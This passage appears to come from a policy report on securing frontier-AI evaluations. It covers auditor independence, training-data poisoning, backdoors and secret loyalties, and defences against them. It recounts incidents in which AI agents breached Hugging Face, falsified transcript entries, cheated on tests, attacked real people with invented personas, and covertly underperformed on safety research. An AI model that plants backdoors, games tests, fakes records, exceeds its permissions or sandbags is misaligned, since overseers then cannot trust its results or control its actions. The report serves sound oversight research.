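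Working on site does not guarantee deep access, but the Anthropic trial is good evidence that on-site assessments can find weaknesses that remote testing would probably miss. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting such assessments, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement.

Embedded assessment removes some security risks. The evaluator can work on the developer's computers in the developer's building, so sensitive files don't have to leave and there is no remote login for an attacker to steal. If the contractor in the Mythos case had needed to be in a particular room to use the model, a borrowed password would have been much less useful.

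On-site access also makes an outside evaluator something close to an insider. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that on-site evaluators are likely to come across more secrets, sometimes by accident, because they attend meetings and talk to staff. A foreign intelligence service that could not recruit a developer's employee might try to recruit an evaluator instead. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, physically separating them from unrelated work, limiting what they can take away, vetting them, and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor. On-site access probably lowers the risk of remote theft but raises the risk of recruitment and overheard conversations.

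The RUSI paper recommends that developers log evaluators' sessions and review their queries, which could expose a thief. But the logs also show the developer which questions the evaluator is asking, and Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. As a compromise, a party that neither side controls could hold the logs and open them only if there are signs of misuse.

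### Pressure on the evaluators

An attacker, or the developer itself, may find it easier to influence an evaluator's conclusions than to deceive the evaluator. A favourable outside report is valuable because readers assume its author is independent, so a corrupted one may do more damage than a false internal summary.

Most of the known pressure on evaluators is commercial and requires no conspiracy. Developers choose whether to take part in evaluations and negotiate the terms, usually in confidence. Evaluators need developers' goodwill to get access to the next model, and some also depend on them for money. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may therefore soften critical conclusions, even if nobody asks them to. Auditors also typically have far less money than the companies they assess, so the threat of a lawsuit over an unwelcome finding could deter them from examining the riskiest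 systems.

The field is also small. The same paper estimates that evaluators specialising in frontier AI safety have only a few hundred full-time staff in total, and that Apollo Research has roughly 15 to 20. An organisation of that size is unlikely to be as secure as a large technology company, but it may hold confidential information about several of them. If two developers rely on the same evaluator, a single recruited or blackmailed employee could distort the outside assessments of both.

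To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also say that fees should not depend on the audit's result and that an auditor should not rely heavily on any one client.

In other industries, rules often treat a client as too important to a firm once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. The paper acknowledges that such a limit would be hard to apply here. Even a firm that audited all six companies in the September 2026 White House accord, and earned the same amount from each, would get nearly 17% of its income from each one, so it would need other business or a higher limit.

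Someone other than the developer could pay instead, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or the whole industry through a levy. The authors would require this from AAL-3 upwards but don't recommend a particular funding model, because there is little evidence about which works best. Insurers at least have a financial reason to want accurate answers.

The proposals also include an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Congress created that board after Enron's auditors failed to stop the company's accounting scandal. An equivalent for AI would set standards and inspect audits, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, which is probably the best test of whether the first team missed something or deliberately ignored it. Brundage and colleagues want many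 of the new body's members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and want several governments to have the power to appoint and remove members, to guard against capture of the body itself.

Such a board would reduce conflicts of interest but not end them, since financial auditing still struggles with them under one. The board would also be another target for attackers. Under the proposal for AAL-3, the oversight body would receive unredacted audit reports, so its files could eventually describe the weaknesses of every frontier developer. Inspectors could reduce that danger by reading the most sensitive reports at the audited company and taking away only their conclusions.

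## Poisoned data and altered models

An attacker who cannot influence the reviewers may still be able to change the model they review. The developer could then release a model that serves someone else's interests, even if every test was honest, every record accurate and every auditor independent.

Banerjee and Aarne divide these attacks into two types. Model sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Model subversion makes a model serve the attacker, and comes in three grades. A model with a broad bias slants all its answers in the same direction. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. A model with a secret loyalty looks for chances to advance someone's interests in any situation, without needing a trigger.

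| Attack | Hypothetical example | Would ordinary evaluation notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A coding model solves fewer problems than it should | Usually, if the loss is large, because benchmarks measure ability directly |
| Broad bias | A model favours one government whenever politics comes up | Yes, if evaluators ask about politics, because the bias appears every time |
| Backdoor | A coding agent writes insecure code only for one government's projects | Rarely, because the testers don't know the trigger |
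| Secret loyalty | A research assistant favours one company's interests when it thinks nobody will notice | Least likely, because the model may recognise a test and behave well |

Sabotage is easy to notice only if the developer knows how good the model should have been. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the damage through perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text:

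damage = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

A rise in perplexity from 10 to 10.5 counts as 5% damage. The effect of bad data depends on the model's size and on how far training has progressed. A developer training a single very large model has no copy trained on clean data for comparison, so it might mistake mild sabotage for a disappointing training run.

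Broad bias in a model, such as a political slant, is easier to find than to fix. Developers struggle to trace it to particular texts among trillions of words, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

### Public data and private data

Developers train a model in two broad stages. During pretraining, it learns from a vast collection of text, most of it from the public web. During post-training, developers use smaller and mostly private datasets to turn it into a useful assistant.

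Anyone can try to poison pretraining data, even without inside access, by publishing text that a developer might later collect. But the attacker has little control over whether the developer collects the text, whether it survives filtering, or whether the model learns the intended lesson from it.

Banerjee and Aarne give one real example. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne's source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. If it is accurate, one person can plant a simple backdoor in a widely used model, although getting a chatbot to break its rules is much easier than making it spy reliably.

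Tampering with post-training usually requires an insider or a stolen login. With that access, the attacker can study the filters and design data that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this data less carefully, because they expect attacks from the internet more than from their own staff. However, some post-training data comes from users or outside contractors, so an attacker does not always need access to the company.

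Someone with enough access could replace a finished model with an altered copy instead of poisoning its training data. A carefully trained substitute would be harder to detect than crude changes to the weights, which leave obvious traces such as a sudden drop in performance compared with earlier saved versions.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, for at least one simple attack, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their pretraining data grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, so larger models, which learn from more text, would take more documents to poison.

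The team, mainly from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random and trained each configuration three times. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. When the trigger appeared, perplexity rose by more than 200. A rise of 50 is enough to make text noticeably worse.

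The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Researchers had assumed in earlier experiments that attackers controlled 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

In post-training too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the training data. The researchers taught existing models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and adding up to 100 times as much clean data made little difference.

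The study is strong evidence about a narrow question. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without post-training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Further clean training gradually weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

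Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* fairly concludes that poisoning may be easier than people had believed. Banerjee and Aarne overstate the result by suggesting that a few documents can poison a model of any size.

### What later experiments add

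The researchers put the study's 250 documents into the training data themselves, so the documents were certain to reach the model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text that outsiders add to other people's web pages would reach training data. The estimate comes from a simulation, and the researchers planted nothing on real sites.

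About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had a place for such text. It survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and then survived filtering 5.5% of the time:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Automated tools make this feasible, but many website owners would have a chance to notice a campaign of that size.

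Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. The models picked up the preference, but post-training on clean data removed much of it. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then put the models through clean post-training. When the trigger appeared, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of tasks, compared with 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion.

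Standard capability benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on them, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

However, the success rate depended heavily on the trigger, and was only 10.5% with a different type. The attack also used far more poison than the 250-document study, since 0.1% of the data is about 500,000 documents by the paper's figures. At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get that many included. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the less effective trigger worked on just 1.4% of tasks, in a single training run. This suggests that an attacker needs much more poison to produce useful behaviour than to produce gibberish, although the two studies measured success differently.

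Larger models kept less of the planted preference in one set of experiments and more of the backdoor in the other. This may be because post-training consists of ordinary conversations. A general preference shows up in these conversations, so training can correct it, but they don't trigger a backdoor, so training leaves it in place. If so, post-training is least effective against the attacks that evaluators are also least likely to notice.

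Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size throughout their tests. That is a long extrapolation from 4 billion parameters. They also tested only a fixed command, so their results don't show whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to each situation.

### Are secret loyalties a present danger?

The closest thing to a working secret loyalty is a laboratory prototype. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three models of up to 32 billion parameters a hidden allegiance to one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

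The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% of conversations where a different politician stood to benefit. So it was broader than a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, but much narrower than a general commitment to serve someone by any available means.

The loyalty was also harder to create than a simple backdoor. Under matching conditions, a simple backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed about 60,000 and still failed in 30% of cases. It was less reliable outside the kind of conversation used in training. When an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition tried to provoke it, the three models showed it in 40–50% of attempts, and versions trained on more diluted data almost never showed it.

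Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence, situational awareness and independence to scheme on an attacker's behalf. The Hugging Face break-in weakens that argument, although nobody had planted a loyalty in the agents involved. The main uncertainty is now whether an attacker could give a capable model a broad and lasting loyalty, and no one has done so in a published experiment.

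*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, cites the case of Grok 4, a deployed frontier model that looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions in July 2025. Musk's company xAI, which built the model, said this was unintended. The case shows that a model can defer to a particular person without its users knowing, but it is not evidence that anyone planted a loyalty.

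Backdoors are therefore a present danger, and narrow loyalties are possible in the laboratory. Broad secret loyalties are still a projected danger, but they deserve attention now because attackers who plant them in advanced AI systems could use them to seize power, a scenario that Forethought's rough research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a loyalty on to its successors, because developers train new models partly on text that older ones produce.

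### Records of where data came from

A provenance record shows where each piece of training data came from, when the developer collected it and what happened to it afterwards. If an AI wrote the text, the record should also name the model. If investigators later find a poisoned source, they can work out which models were trained on it.

Provenance records cannot show that a source was honest, since a poisoned web page may have an accurate address and date. They are more useful against someone who changes a dataset inside the company, because the altered version no longer matches the logged one. Keeping complete records of every training step would take an enormous amount of storage, and nobody has yet found a practical way to do it for the largest models.

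### Signed checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The developer can compute a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and sign the hash with a secret cryptographic key. Before release, a separate team can use the signed hash to confirm that the model on the servers is the one the evaluators tested.

Checking that the model in use is the one that was tested is the best defence against an attacker swapping one model for another. Without this check, the oversight process could rely on test results from a different model. Developers need to repeat the check after release, because an attacker could make the swap then.

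A valid signature doesn't show that the model was clean before signing. A backdoor introduced through the training data will be in the signed checkpoint too. Signing is also less useful during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with. An attacker who obtains the signing key can sign their own model.

### Audits of data and models

Data audits work best on small datasets. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate how concerning each conversation was in random samples of 100. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are small, but correctly flagging one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

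Random sampling is very unlikely to catch the kind of attack in the 250-document study. If a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain none. A filter can scan every document, but even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag a million harmless ones. The developer could discard them all and lose some good data, but it could not have people check each one.

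Researchers have also produced poisoned data that passed filters built to catch it. Passing an audit is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean. Developers can at least test whether a filter still works by planting known bad samples and checking that it removes them.

The success of a model audit depends heavily on what the auditors can access. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed.

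Lamerton and Roger similarly found that auditors using five static questioning methods never detected the loyalty without knowing which politician it served, even if they knew the condition that activated it. Auditors who knew the politician detected the loyalty 17% of the time with the most successful method. The researchers did not test methods that examine a model's internals, which may do better.

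According to the ICML paper, defenders can exploit the fact that a secret loyalty must serve someone in particular. An auditor can list the people and organisations with the means and motive to compromise a model, then compare how the model treats each of them. Testing 100 candidates under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. A frontier developer could probably afford this, but the search will fail if none of the tested conditions triggers the loyalty.

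The auditor also needs to test clean models for comparison, because a suspicious answer alone proves little. One model that Lamerton and Roger had not altered gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the most leading tests.

### Separation of duties

Two-person approval can protect training as well as test results. No single person, including an executive, should be able to choose the data, approve the filters and sign the finished model.

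Banerjee and Aarne also suggest compartmentalising the data filters among different teams. They acknowledge that, besides the usual loss of speed, this may produce worse filters and leaves only a few powerful people with full knowledge of the filtering. Separation of duties does not protect against poisoned data from the public web, because every employee involved may be acting honestly.

### Living with uncertainty

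None of these checks can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, so developers also need to limit what a compromised model could do. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, partly because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. This advantage depends on the defender inspecting them, and it is smaller when the defender doesn't know the trigger.

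Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. A monitor can block an unapproved command without identifying what triggered it. This works well for obviously dangerous actions, but less well for a slightly biased analysis or a subtle flaw in code. An insider with access to the training systems might also be able to alter the monitor.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. An attacker would then have to compromise more than one company, unless the models had all been trained on the same poisoned public data.

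## AI agents that interfere with their own evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running. There is no sign that anyone had tampered with the models. Threat models such as RUSI's treat people as the attackers and the AI model mainly as an asset to protect. The July attack is the best reason so far to list the AI model as an attacker too.

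By May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had broken out of sandboxes, made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

An AI agent has access to the evaluation process from the start of a test. The test gives it a computer, tools and sometimes an internet connection, and its activity produces much of the record that reviewers later read. AISI's sandbox experiment showed that an agent inside the test environment can also learn a good deal about who is testing it.

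An AI agent also runs as many copies. If it tries to leave the sandbox in one run out of 1,000, a test with 20,000 runs should produce about 20 attempts. The copies have had the same training, so an argument that persuades one is likely to persuade others, whereas a spy who wants ten accomplices has to persuade ten different people.

An AI agent can also interfere with its evaluation without direction from anyone outside. If it is only trying to pass the test, investigators have no sponsor to find. A recruited employee, by contrast, has a handler, and perhaps payments or travel plans that they can trace, and even a model with a secret loyalty acts on someone's behalf.

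### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the attack. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which left many agents with no honest way to pass.

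Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and on 26 June one gained administrator access to an internal software repository. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused the repository to go down. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and switched to a clean copy of the repository, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July and began launching tens of thousands of agents. Within about a day, some of them were messaging one another again.

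OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 1,200 of them found the new message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

The agents concluded from the ExploitGym paper that handing in the flags would not be enough, because an automated scorer would also check their transcripts, the step-by-step records of their reasoning and actions, and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI's scorer did not include it. As far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, the agents could have had perfect scores by handing in the flags.

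The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. They mostly wanted information about the oversight process. The Decoder's earlier article gave their motive as stealing the answers, but they could already generate the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They cheated even though they believed somebody would read their transcripts, and that belief gave them a reason to attack the transcripts.

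About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 using the board during the attack, more than 90% joined in, usually soon after they arrived. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and against the rules, but thought it would help the other agents. One agent acted as a manager and handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group.

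OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder.

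Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This incident is closer to the falsified test result in a threat model than anything that happened at Hugging Face, because the agents changed part of the evaluation.

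### How the investigators worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for six days in all, and each return visit substantially changed their understanding of events. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have published a noticeably worse account.

OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the message board and roughly 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

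The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators state that the text marks every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

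An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers no longer had access to the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, accounted for the other 5% or so. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens and three people could not read them all in six days. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had lied. They therefore warn that their picture of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable.

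### Why a transcript is not proof

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries, where the record of what a command did or returned did not match what had happened. Every false entry the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot. But at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and careful alterations would be harder to find, so the 7% may count only transcripts with clumsy alterations.

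The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The summary's typical example of the worst cases is an agent that attached a misleading description to a malicious code change. The rarity is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but a false statement written to deceive the scorer also misleads any person who reads it.

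The investigators found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript. Most transcripts had small gaps, often because the agent's computing environment had restarted, so a gap alone does not show tampering.

Write-once storage would not help against this kind of forgery, because the entry is already false when it is stored. Reviewers need to compare the entry with a second record from somewhere the agent cannot alter, such as the network or the machine under attack. If the two disagree, the developer should treat the test result as void until it knows why.

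The investigators made such a comparison by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check tested whether important transcripts were missing, but it could not show that every entry in the collected transcripts was true.

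### AISI's incident

AISI discovered an incident in its own testing on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out what a capable human attacker could achieve with the models.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

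In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

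About three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

AISI had also made mistakes in setting some of the tasks, so the agent concluded that it could not succeed within the intended limits. These mistakes only partly explain its behaviour, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went beyond the limits. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive people, and AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

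### Why Mythos 5 carried on

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. AISI's researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work up to the attack and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful, according to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). When they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, Mythos 5 attacked just as often.

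The model sometimes agreed that the attack would do harm and went ahead anyway. In other cases it wrongly reasoned that the target was part of the simulation. It never made the opposite mistake of treating a simulated target as real. A model that was merely confused should sometimes err in both directions, so AISI describes this as motivated reasoning, in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it continue. AISI found motivated reasoning more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models.

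Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the transcript. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The other models had the same opportunity, so the test's design cannot be the only cause of the attack.

Motivated reasoning is a particular problem for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. If the model has convinced itself that a real victim is fictional, its reasoning looks like that of a model doing a permitted exercise. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports AISI's warning that this weakens any safety measure that relies on reading the reasoning. Anthropic says its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but AISI tested the model without them.

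The problem extends beyond Anthropic. On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### AISI's changes to its testing

In its incident report, AISI promised monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, and tighter control over which parts of the internet an agent can reach. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding checks that every task can be solved by the intended route. It later published an update, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, on 1 October.

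iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed at the time. Anthropic ran a larger search after its own incidents, with Claude reviewing 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. This search found no further cases as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about. Both searches are worth doing, but they rely on transcripts, and Anthropic also relied on one of its own models to judge them.

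A model tested without internet access may look less dangerous than it is, because a human attacker has the internet. Punto Informatico reports that AISI has decided to run future evaluations offline, which goes further than AISI's own promise to justify access case by case. As a compromise, a developer could give the agent copies of the websites and tools it needs, although a capable agent may notice that they are copies.

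### Cheating in ordinary evaluations

The incidents are extreme cases of something evaluators routinely see. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against the rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Across its cyber evaluations, AISI found that every model it checked had attempted to cheat without being prompted to.

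The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These are minimum figures, since the automated monitor AISI used to find the attempts probably missed some.

Common methods included looking up solutions online and attacking a system other than the intended target. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model used an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

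When asked about their cheating, the models did not consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

How cheating affects a safety decision depends on what the test measures. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol can solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks without cheating. In the worst case, where every attempt to cheat goes unnoticed and succeeds on a task the model would otherwise have failed, its score rises to nearly 53%. The developer would overestimate the danger and might add protections that the model doesn't need. Cheating on a test of good behaviour is worse, because it makes an unsafe model look safe.

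AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and believes that no successful cheating has affected those results. That belief is reasonable for the tests AISI describes, but it depends on accurate transcripts, which the July agents had already learned to falsify. Cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AISI. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, searched its past transcripts and found several cases of models successfully cheating on coding and hacking tests, for instance by finding published answers online.

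### Weaker work on safety research

A model can also corrupt oversight by doing poor work and not disclosing it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done this. After staff noticed it abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the task appeared to be research into making AI more capable, and about 10% when it appeared to be safety research.

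That is more than a third less work, but the difference would be very hard to see in a single project. With 100 graded items under each description, a gap this large could easily be luck. A developer would need roughly 500 under each to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, assuming the items are independent. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

OpenAI has not found the exact cause. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially none. Astra's weaker work was associated with ethical doubts about the task. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. After an open refusal, the researchers know they need someone else to do the work, whereas covert underperformance may convince them that a promising method has failed.

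In April, AISI tested whether Anthropic's models would continue sabotaging safety research once the sabotage was under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused to help with safety research, whereas refusals had been frequent in earlier rounds of testing. AISI urges caution about these results because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Astra's behaviour is another reason for caution, since a low refusal rate is reassuring only if the model does the work properly.

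### Attack, bad habit or poor containment?

People who agree on these facts disagree about what kind of threat they represent. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one. There are good grounds for calling the attack adversarial, since the agents knew they were breaking the rules, organised themselves and worked on falsifying the evidence. But they rarely set out to deceive people, and the investigators did not find that they had any goal beyond passing their tests.

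That makes it plausible that the agents had learned to game tests. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for a passing score, and if a shortcut earns that score during training, the model learns to look for shortcuts. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and concluded that training methods substantially shape the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents followed one another's instructions so readily.

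However, test-gaming is a poor explanation for Astra's behavior. Weaker work lowers a score, so a model optimizing only for scores would have put equal effort into both kinds of task.

Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, puts more weight on how people ran the tests. He told Scientific American that in the recent incidents OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. Better monitoring would probably have shortened all of these incidents. But poor monitoring does not explain why Mythos 5 attacked so much more often than other models from the same starting point, and Astra stayed within its permissions, so there was nothing to contain in its case.

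| Reading | Where to expect interference | First remedy | What the remedy could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial conduct | Wherever the agent's aims conflict with its overseers', including when it reviews other agents | Treat the model as an untrusted insider and have people or unrelated models check its work | Problems buried in more text than the checkers can read |
| Test-gaming learned in training | Around scorers, answers and test records | Set only solvable tasks and stop rewarding shortcuts in training | Poor work that earns no extra score |
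| Poor containment | Wherever the agent has an unwatched way out | Limit network access and monitor tests live | Anything harmful that the agent has permission to do |

To find out more, METR has proposed that outside researchers be able to run the models involved, search their training data for similar behaviour, and retrain models without particular parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The July investigators could do none of these things with the model mainly responsible. Until someone does this work, test-gaming remains the best-supported explanation for the Hugging Face attack, while poor containment helps explain how far it went.

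A developer has to protect its tests before it knows why its agents interfered with them. Records that the agents cannot reach and reviewers that do not share their training are useful whatever the cause. The cause matters more when the developer decides whether the problem is over. If the agents had learned a bad habit, retraining might remove it, and finding no interference in the next test would be encouraging. If they were pursuing aims of their own, the same result could mean that they had become better at hiding them.

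## Comparison with state-backed campaigns

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a state-backed campaign has a sponsor that provides money, legal cover and diplomatic denials, and the campaign can continue after any single operation fails. Public discussion of the threat to AI developers tends to conflate three activities. A state may break into a developer to learn its secrets, or use the developer's models to attack someone else. A company may also copy a model by sending millions of queries to its public service, which need not involve a government.

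### Phishing at an AI developer

In May 2024 the email security company Proofpoint described a small phishing campaign whose emails carried software for spying on the recipient's computer. The emails went to fewer than ten people, all of whom appeared to have a connection to one leading US AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that the same group, known as SweetSpecter, had targeted its employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI said its defences had stopped the emails before they reached employees' work inboxes.

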